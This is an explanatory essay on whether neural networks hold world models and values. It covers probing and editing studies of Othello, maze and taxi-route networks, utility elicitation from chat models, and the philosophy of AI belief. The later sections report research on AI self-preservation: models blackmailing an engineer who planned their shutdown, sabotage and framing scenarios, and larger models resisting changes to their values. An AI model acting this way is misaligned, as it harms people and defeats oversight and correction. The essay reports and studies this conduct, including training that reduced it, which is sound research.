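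Of every five original patients, two had normal blood pressure anyway, so the observer already knows how the treatments work for them. Treatment 1 succeeds for both and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole group. The other three had raised blood pressure, and their results don't show what would happen if a drug lowered it, so they could shift that figure by up to 60 points in either direction. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

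If 90% of the original patients had had normal blood pressure and treatment 1 still had a 20-point advantage among them, the remaining 10% could not have reversed it. The observer could then be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a decision. This condition is more likely to hold if the new situation was common in the old environment. They also prove that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or unfair, because those beliefs concern what would have happened if it had acted differently.

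## Looking for world models and goals inside trained networks

If an engineer could see the model of the world inside each of Bellot and colleagues' two medical AIs, she would know in advance which one would switch treatments. The glider program's programmer knows where to look for its model and goal. But nobody wrote the internal states of a trained network, so researchers have to work out what those states stand for, if anything. Rajcic and Søgaard probed weights without success, but most researchers look at *activations*, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes a particular input.

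### Reading activations and editing them

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some feature of the world from a network's activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation x by a fitted weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

If the feature is whether a square on a board is empty, a high score means the square is empty. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. A *non-linear* probe is a small neural network. It can find features that no weighted sum would reveal, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

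An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read the count in Worley's letter-counting loop perfectly, even though nothing the loop does next depends on that count. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe the network's behaviour. The behaviour has to change in the way expected if the network uses the feature, since scrambling the activations at random would change it too. Goldstein and Levinstein match the two methods to two of their conditions on representation: probes test whether internal states carry information about the world, and interventions test whether those states cause behaviour.

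### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known use of both methods is several years old and involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of every disc, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

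Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network only on such lists. Its vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, since the four central squares are already full when play begins. Its weights started out random, so it began with no information that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

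They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe can get nearly three-quarters of the squares right even from an untrained network, so that network is the baseline for judging the trained one. Training the network barely improved the linear probe's accuracy but greatly improved the non-linear probe's.

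For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and gradually adjusted the activations in the later layers until the probe reported a different colour there. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. That result is especially hard to explain by memory, since those positions cannot have appeared in training.

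Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, a linear probe classified 99.6% of them correctly, up from about 75%. "Mine" refers to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. To recover "black" from "mine", a probe has to reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do.

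The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the direction that the probe had found for "mine", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the edit. But from about the middle of the game, they often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Their edits still worked late in the game, so the network apparently uses both the board and these simpler methods.

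Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to larger language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven models on Othello and report that the models learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy by a method that doesn't need labelled boards. They take this as much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. It is good evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke. But as Landau and Keren argued about other models, agreement between networks doesn't by itself show what their states represent.

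### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can make legal moves while representing little about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Two different positions can allow the same next moves, and the same hundred moves after those, and differ only in which longer sequences are legal.

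Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between places where real taxis in Manhattan had picked up and dropped off passengers. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random wanderings. The last column below shows how often a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination:

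| Trained on | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations after both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% |
| Random routes | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

The first network found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

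This mattered when the researchers forced detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its journeys when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, but only 6% when the chance was 10%. A driver with a street map in mind would have found another way. So a probe can locate the taxi nine times in ten even when the network gets lost after a few detours.

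Li and colleagues built two Othello networks, and only the one trained on random games passed the same tests. The other was trained on championship games, which cover only a small part of what can happen in Othello. It usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as it had to continue from moves other than its own. The claim that Othello networks contain a board therefore applies to particular networks trained on particular games.

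A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarised them differed for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

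Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the boards the networks produced were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, because a network can use the colours of discs that affect the next move without keeping an accurate record of the others.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numerical coordinates and added small errors during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how well linear probes recovered two sets of quantities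 (1 is perfect):

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two positions seems to calculate forces, as Newton did. The one given 100 seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions are better. So a network without a force law may still have a coherent model. But Liu and colleagues read these quantities without editing them, so the experiment doesn't establish that either network uses what the probes found.

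### What an agent with many goals must contain

There is also a mathematical argument that some systems must contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the probabilities of events in an agent's environment just by giving the agent goals and watching its first move.

Suppose the calculating hospital robot accepts any goal a nurse types in. The nurse tells it to press a green or red button and then call the lift 100 times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the lift works at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the lift works more than k times. The robot can't affect the lift, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome. If the lift works nine times in ten, the robot will press red for every k up to 89 and green from 90 onwards. The nurse can infer that the lift works about 90% of the time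 just from which button the robot presses for each k.

Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning recovers every such probability P with an error of no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals the agent can handle, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The lift goal has 201 steps: the button, then 100 calls and 100 outcomes. With P = 0.9, the error is at most 0.03 for a perfect agent and 0.042 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it is rather unreliable.

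The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state completely and makes no random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, although the latter have to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. However, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

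The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem, because they did badly after detours and so lacked the competence it requires. The more important limit is that the theorem concerns the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that stored the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, but like the table of glider patterns, it would contain no separate model for an engineer to correct.

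### Cheese or the top right-hand corner

Researchers have looked for goals in the same way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a 3.5-million-weight network that another team had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward.

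When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes sent the mouse to it and sometimes to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues examined 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. "It wants cheese" and "it wants the corner" are therefore both incomplete descriptions of this network.

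About halfway through the network there are 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels and found eleven with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these, they replaced the activations in all eleven with ones recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, though they seem to carry other information as well.

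The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, particularly for places far from the route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

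Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but they could be described about as well as information about where the cheese is. A real mouse that is tricked about where the cheese is will go to the wrong place, though it likes cheese as much as before. Raising an activation may likewise have changed the network's information about where the cheese was without changing its goal. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the paper, describes a second kind of edit that is ambiguous in the same way. It takes the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracts it as the network runs. The mouse then ignores the cheese. This could be because the network no longer steers towards cheese or because it runs as if there were none.

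An engineer can edit the glider program's test without changing its grid, but nobody has found a similar division in the maze network. Redirecting the mouse doesn't require one, since the same edit works under either description. The division would matter to someone who wanted to know what the network would do with accurate information.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied the same methods to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model read a grid as text, with one symbol for each square. It reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. It did worse in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

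A key that served no purpose did affect the model's moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. That seems likely, and it means that an observer who assumed the model had only the goal in its instructions would have mispredicted some of its moves.

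To find out what the model represented, they trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe identified 39% in the setting where the non-linear probe did best. The decoded map usually put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it also marked several neighbouring cells and often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but a probe for the model's plan got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing.

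Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves were good ones according to the map decoded from it. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map rather than from failing to pursue the goal. If so, that partly answers the question about the mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time.

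This conclusion should be treated with caution. More of the model's moves were right in the real grid than on the decoded map, which is odd if the map guided them. Accuracy rose above the real-grid figure only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which makes it easier for any move to count as right. The 57.9% also needs a baseline, because there are only four moves and two of them usually lead towards the goal in an open grid. A mistaken move would therefore often count as right even on a map with the goal in a random place. Since the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, a mistake in the decoded map could come from either the model or the probe.

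The first interventions to test whether the model uses this map were inconclusive. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or at the last position before the answer. Editing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer at the symbols for the grid is much like giving the model another grid to read, so it provides little evidence about which internal states form the map. By the standard that the Othello experiments met, the map is information that the model contains and may or may not use.

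### How much still depends on the labels

Successful edits rule out some explanations that behaviour alone does not. If an Othello network had only memorised sequences of moves, changing a disc on an impossible board wouldn't have produced the right predictions for that board. Richens and colleagues warn that this evidence may be circular, because expecting a network to respond sensibly to a change in its world model assumes that it has one. That would be a problem if the edits always succeeded, but some of Arghal and colleagues' edits had no effect, so the test can fail.

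Edits are less help in choosing between descriptions of the same state. Changing a disc from "white" to "black" with the first Othello probe left an average of 0.12 mistakes, and changing it from "yours" to "mine" with the second left 0.10. Both labels work because, once we know whose turn it is, we can work out either one from the other. Nanda and colleagues needed other evidence that "mine" is closer to how the network operates, and found components that respond only to one player's moves. In the maze, the channels that track cheese might equally be tracking a patch of yellow, since the two always appeared together. To find out, we would have to put something yellow that isn't cheese in the maze, which is another behavioural experiment.

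A researcher can also miss a feature by not thinking to look for it. Someone who probed Liu and colleagues' long-memory network only for forces would have found them represented fairly well, at about 0.9, and might have concluded that the network had an imperfect Newtonian model. They would have discovered the ellipses only by training another probe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. Richens and colleagues' method needs no probe, but someone still has to supply the list of states in which to express the goals.

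The need for labels also makes it harder to find what a system gets wrong. Researchers usually train a probe on the truth, such as the real board or the real grid, so it works best where the network's picture of the world is accurate. The two medical AIs disagree about something that their original patients' records can't settle, so those records provide no correct answer to train a probe on. An engineer would have to find the disagreement some other way, or wait for the first patients to take the second drug.

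## Whether chat models have values

To find out what goal a maze-solving network pursues, an engineer has to move the cheese and see where the network goes. With a chat model, she can also ask what it prefers. The answers are more orderly than many researchers expected, but they change with how she asks. They also don't settle whether any values would belong to the network, a character it has learned to play, or a single conversation.

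### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models such questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers generally asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick a particular letter.

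They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts a number into a probability, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large numbers. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1, the kayak has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

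Many sets of choices would not fit this formula. For example, no utility function fits a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form such a cycle, but Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1% of triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

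Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less inclined to accept changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

The lack of cycles is good evidence that something like a single ranking lies behind a model's choices, but weaker evidence that the model cares about the outcomes. A shop's price list has no cycles either, and a model that had only learned how good or bad people consider various events would also give coherent answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. They also trained linear probes that could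 predict utilities from a model's activations. But as with the map decoded from a language model in a grid, a probe alone doesn't establish that the model uses the information it decodes.

The exchange rates need careful reading because a small preference can produce a large rate. Mazeika and colleagues described the utility of N lives in each country with a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Multiplying the number of American lives by ten adds 0.2 × ln(10), or 0.46, so ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. Yet with the variances in the earlier example, a difference of 0.46 means that the model picks Japan only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a were 1, the same difference would give an exchange rate of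 about 1.6 to 1. A rate of ten to one may therefore arise partly because the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives.

### When "no preference" is an option

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested the result about nationality by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

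The four-point scale may force GPT-4o to make up a preference, but its "no preference" answers on the five-point scale may not reveal its values either. A company would train a model to give that answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Similarly, a manager may sincerely rate two groups of applicants as equal and still pick from the same group whenever there is one job left. We would call this a bias, but we wouldn't infer that the manager would trade ten good applicants from one group for one from the other. A sharper test would ask the model to choose between ten lives in one country and one in another, with "no preference" available, because an agent that values all lives equally should then choose the ten.

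Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a third experiment, models rated cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed. Asking for an explanation before the rating made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions, and so did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

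Some of these changes may be compatible with stable values. Thinking about reasons might properly change a judgement, and a career coach may look for different things in a letter than an employer does. But reversing a list of answers gives nobody a reason to change their mind, so the change it causes is the hardest to reconcile with stable values.

Mazeika and colleagues had also checked robustness, and found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. Both sets of results can be right, because the model still had to choose between two outcomes in all of these variations.

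Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that always picks "A" when it has no strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues call this a learned strategy for expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit better. But the fit would also improve if the model had a bias towards "A" that overwhelms weak preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts this behaviour against the model, since one of its conditions for treating a model's probabilities as stable preferences is that two labels for the same option should be equally likely.

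### What later tests found

Coherent rankings also appear in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, for outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

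The next step was to test whether the rankings affected behaviour, and the paper's subtitle calls the result "a utility-behavior gap". If a model says that it prefers one outcome to another but works no differently when the better one is at stake, that outcome isn't an incentive for it, and its utilities predict its answers to a certain kind of question and little else. The open-ended choices in *Utility Engineering* don't show that a model's utilities affect anything else it does, because naming a painting to save is still answering a question.

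Inconsistency between formats has also persisted. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models' judgments of a user's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. If a model rates one flight as worth $50 more to a traveller than another, it should also rate the two as equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, particularly between different types of question. This is indirect evidence about a model's own values, since the preferences were the user's, but the failure resembles the one Khan and colleagues found.

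Large models rank outcomes coherently if researchers keep the format fixed, and this narrow finding has held up best. Khan and colleagues' warning that a ranking from one format may not predict answers in another has also held up. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that models have "genuine internal utilities". That claim requires the ranking to guide what models do, and the newer evidence is least favourable on that point.

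### The network and its characters

Mazeika and colleagues also had one network, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as various American politicians. They only added an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden" before the question. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The weights were the same each time, so if the network has values of its own, they can't simply be whatever values its answers express.

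Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who writes on the philosophy of AI, describes such behaviour as *role-play*. The underlying network continues text, and in a chat it writes what a certain character would say. The helpful assistant is one such character, and it is usually the default only because the developer trained the network to play it. Shanahan adds that the network may role-play a distribution of characters at once.

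In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chat model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then asks what the object was. If the model regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Unlike a human player, the model need not have chosen an object at the start. Preferences might work the same way. When a prompt forces the model to choose between a kayak and a horse, the choice may determine what the character wants rather than report an existing preference.

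The role-play view doesn't settle whether anything in a chat model has wants, because a network may differ from an actor. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish crown, but we know that the actor has other wants, such as applause or a salary, and nobody has shown that a network has anything corresponding to these. It also makes no difference to the recipient of a threatening email whether it came from a villain or from a network playing one.

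A trained character can be more stable than a part in a play. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a theory, the persona selection model, of why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs. Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that the network can behave differently from the character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage medical research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when that AI was called Claude. They also found that models answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, even after training on Claude's values, and that the difference persisted in the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5.

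Those values seem to belong at least partly to the character, which the network plays more reliably when the text uses the character's name. If they belonged to the network, changing the name should make no difference.

### One conversation as the bearer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, looks for the bearer in the conversation. He considers several candidates, which Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out along with Chalmers's reasons:

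- The *model* is a set of numbers, and numbers do nothing until a computer uses them.
- A *hardware instance* is a particular set of chips running the model. One set serves many users, and a conversation can move from one set to another without anyone noticing.
- A *virtual instance* is a running copy of the model that several sets of chips may support in turn. But a company can switch a conversation to another model partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
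- A *thread* is the series of instances that handle one conversation, each of which receives the text so far from the one before.

Chalmers favours the thread. A thread remains the same thread when different servers handle it, just as an online shopping basket does. A kind of memory links its stages. In the debate about personal identity, Chalmers likewise sympathises with the view that a person persists through psychological links such as memory.

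Congdon objects that two models could take turns writing a single reply, one token each, and the result would probably still be coherent. On his view, if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of individual tokens. He may be right about the underlying computation, but a thread that lasts only one token is too short to have values, since it has no time to adapt to changed circumstances.

The best choice of bearer for the values may depend on what someone wants to predict. A user wants to know what will happen next in a conversation, and the thread is a good unit for that. A developer releases weights that will support millions of threads, so she needs to know which values will appear in which contexts, including those where the assistant takes on a different persona.

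### Quasi-desires and the ELIZA objection

Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". He defines a *quasi-desire* in the same way. Dennett offered a similar condition as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so he avoids claiming that threads literally believe or want things. Someone who thinks that real desires require consciousness can therefore agree that a chat model quasi-desires to help with a puzzle.

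This idea makes quasi-desires common. Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon thinks this makes the idea too weak. ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions by matching keywords, so one could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. But talking to a modern chat model seems different in kind, and Congdon argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether such models have quasi-beliefs or real ones.

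Chalmers can accept the point about ELIZA, since a quasi-desire need not involve any mental state, but he doesn't have to accept this particular quasi-desire. If ELIZA wanted to know about a user's family, it would use what the user had already said and stop asking once it had the answer. It does neither reliably. "It turns statements into questions" predicts its behaviour better and is just as short. A modern chat model that is helping with a puzzle will drop a solution that fails, ask for a missing clue and try another approach, so "it wants to solve the puzzle" predicts much more. This difference in how well the interpretations predict behaviour may be large enough to explain why the two programs seem different in kind.

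The word is also useful in practice, because researchers who want to know whether a model will resist a change to its instructions can discuss its quasi-desires without first agreeing about consciousness or intentionality. Congdon is right that this postpones the deeper question, but researchers can still run the experiment.

Congdon's other objection is that one instruction can reverse a chat model's quasi-beliefs. If a user tells it to act as a villain, it will soon say the opposite of what it said before, which Congdon thinks looks more like a prediction about a context than a psychological state. He suggests saying that models "predict" and "steer" instead of "believe" and "desire". The objection is strong for the network as a whole but weaker for a thread, because a villain that keeps scheming for the next fifty messages is predictable in the way quasi-desires are supposed to make it.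 Congdon allows that some preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, persist across conversations, but he thinks there are few of them.

### Whether the beliefs and desires are real

Philosophers who take up the question that Chalmers sets aside disagree about where to begin. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) begin with words, asking whether a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written, or like a librarian, who has thoughts. Even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human text the model was trained on. New names are harder to explain this way, because no earlier text connects them with what they name. A model might, for example, find an unknown fault in a program, call it "the Tuesday fault" and keep using the name.

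One explanation is that the model intended to refer to the fault. Interpretationists can readily accept this if attributing the intention explains the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. Their argument depends on interpretationism, and novelty alone doesn't show that the model had the intention. A compiler also invents labels for places in a new program, and its designers' rules are enough to explain what those labels refer to. Someone who favours the librarian has to show that no comparably simple explanation works for the model.

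Goldstein and Levinstein require internal representations and dispositions to act, not just a good interpretation of what a model writes. They think language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. Some of the best evidence comes from games in which a player's best move depends on what others do.

Models have since done more that looks like action. In one fictional scenario that Kutasov and colleagues describe, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some models reasoned that shutdown would keep them from achieving their assigned goal, and threatened to expose the affair. Their reasoning has the same structure as the hospital robot's calculation about its off switch. But such behaviour became more common when the AI had another name, and the preferences that models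 express in surveys may not become incentives. Goldstein and Levinstein's caution still seems reasonable if a desire must reliably produce action.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this is the wrong place to start. They begin with ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that answering a question well is evidence of knowledge, that knowledge implies belief, and that doing something for a reason implies an intention. They conclude that advanced chat models have the full set of cognitive states, though they make no claim about consciousness. To the objection that such a model "just" predicts the next word, they reply that describing the mechanism doesn't rule out a mental description, just as describing a person as a lot of firing cells doesn't rule out that the person has beliefs.

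That reply is persuasive, but Cappelen and Dever's argument depends mostly on its first step. ELIZA asked questions, and we don't conclude that it wanted to know the answers. To explain why ChatGPT's answers are different, Cappelen and Dever need to show that it answers in the full sense of the word, which is much of what their opponents dispute. The range and flexibility of ChatGPT's answers support their case more than the fact that people call them answers.

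Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye disagree, holding that meaning something by one's words requires certain intentions and denying that language models have them. Paul Grice gave a well-known version of such a requirement. On his account, a speaker who means that it is raining intends the listener to believe it, partly because the listener recognises that intention. A parrot that says "it's raining" has no such intention, even if the sentence is true and the listener takes an umbrella.

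Cappelen and Dever infer intentions from a model's conduct, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it has them, so the dispute is about what can be evidence of an intention. The dispute also affects how to interpret the surveys. If a model can't mean anything, then "I value honesty" is not its testimony about itself. The sentence may still help someone predict what the model will do, as a fuel gauge helps a driver without meaning anything by its reading. A developer who tries to give a model values has to test whether such sentences do predict its behavior.

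### Training a model to refuse, or to explain

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop models from misbehaving in scenarios like the one with the engineer. Their tests gave models the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Then they tried examples that also discussed the AI's values and reasons. Finally, they replaced the scenarios with ordinary chats in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

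| Training examples | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and discusses its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| AI advises a user about a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it never showed an AI in the situation used in the tests. This is good evidence that the training changed something more general than the model's response to situations it had seen in training. The model trained on advice also did better overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit for misbehaviour.

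The last row shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce the final version, Claude reread each conversation alongside part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote its reply to fit that text. Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model now acts *for* those reasons. It may have learned to play a more principled character, which on the role-play view could be all a model can learn.

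In another experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other training carried over poorly to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

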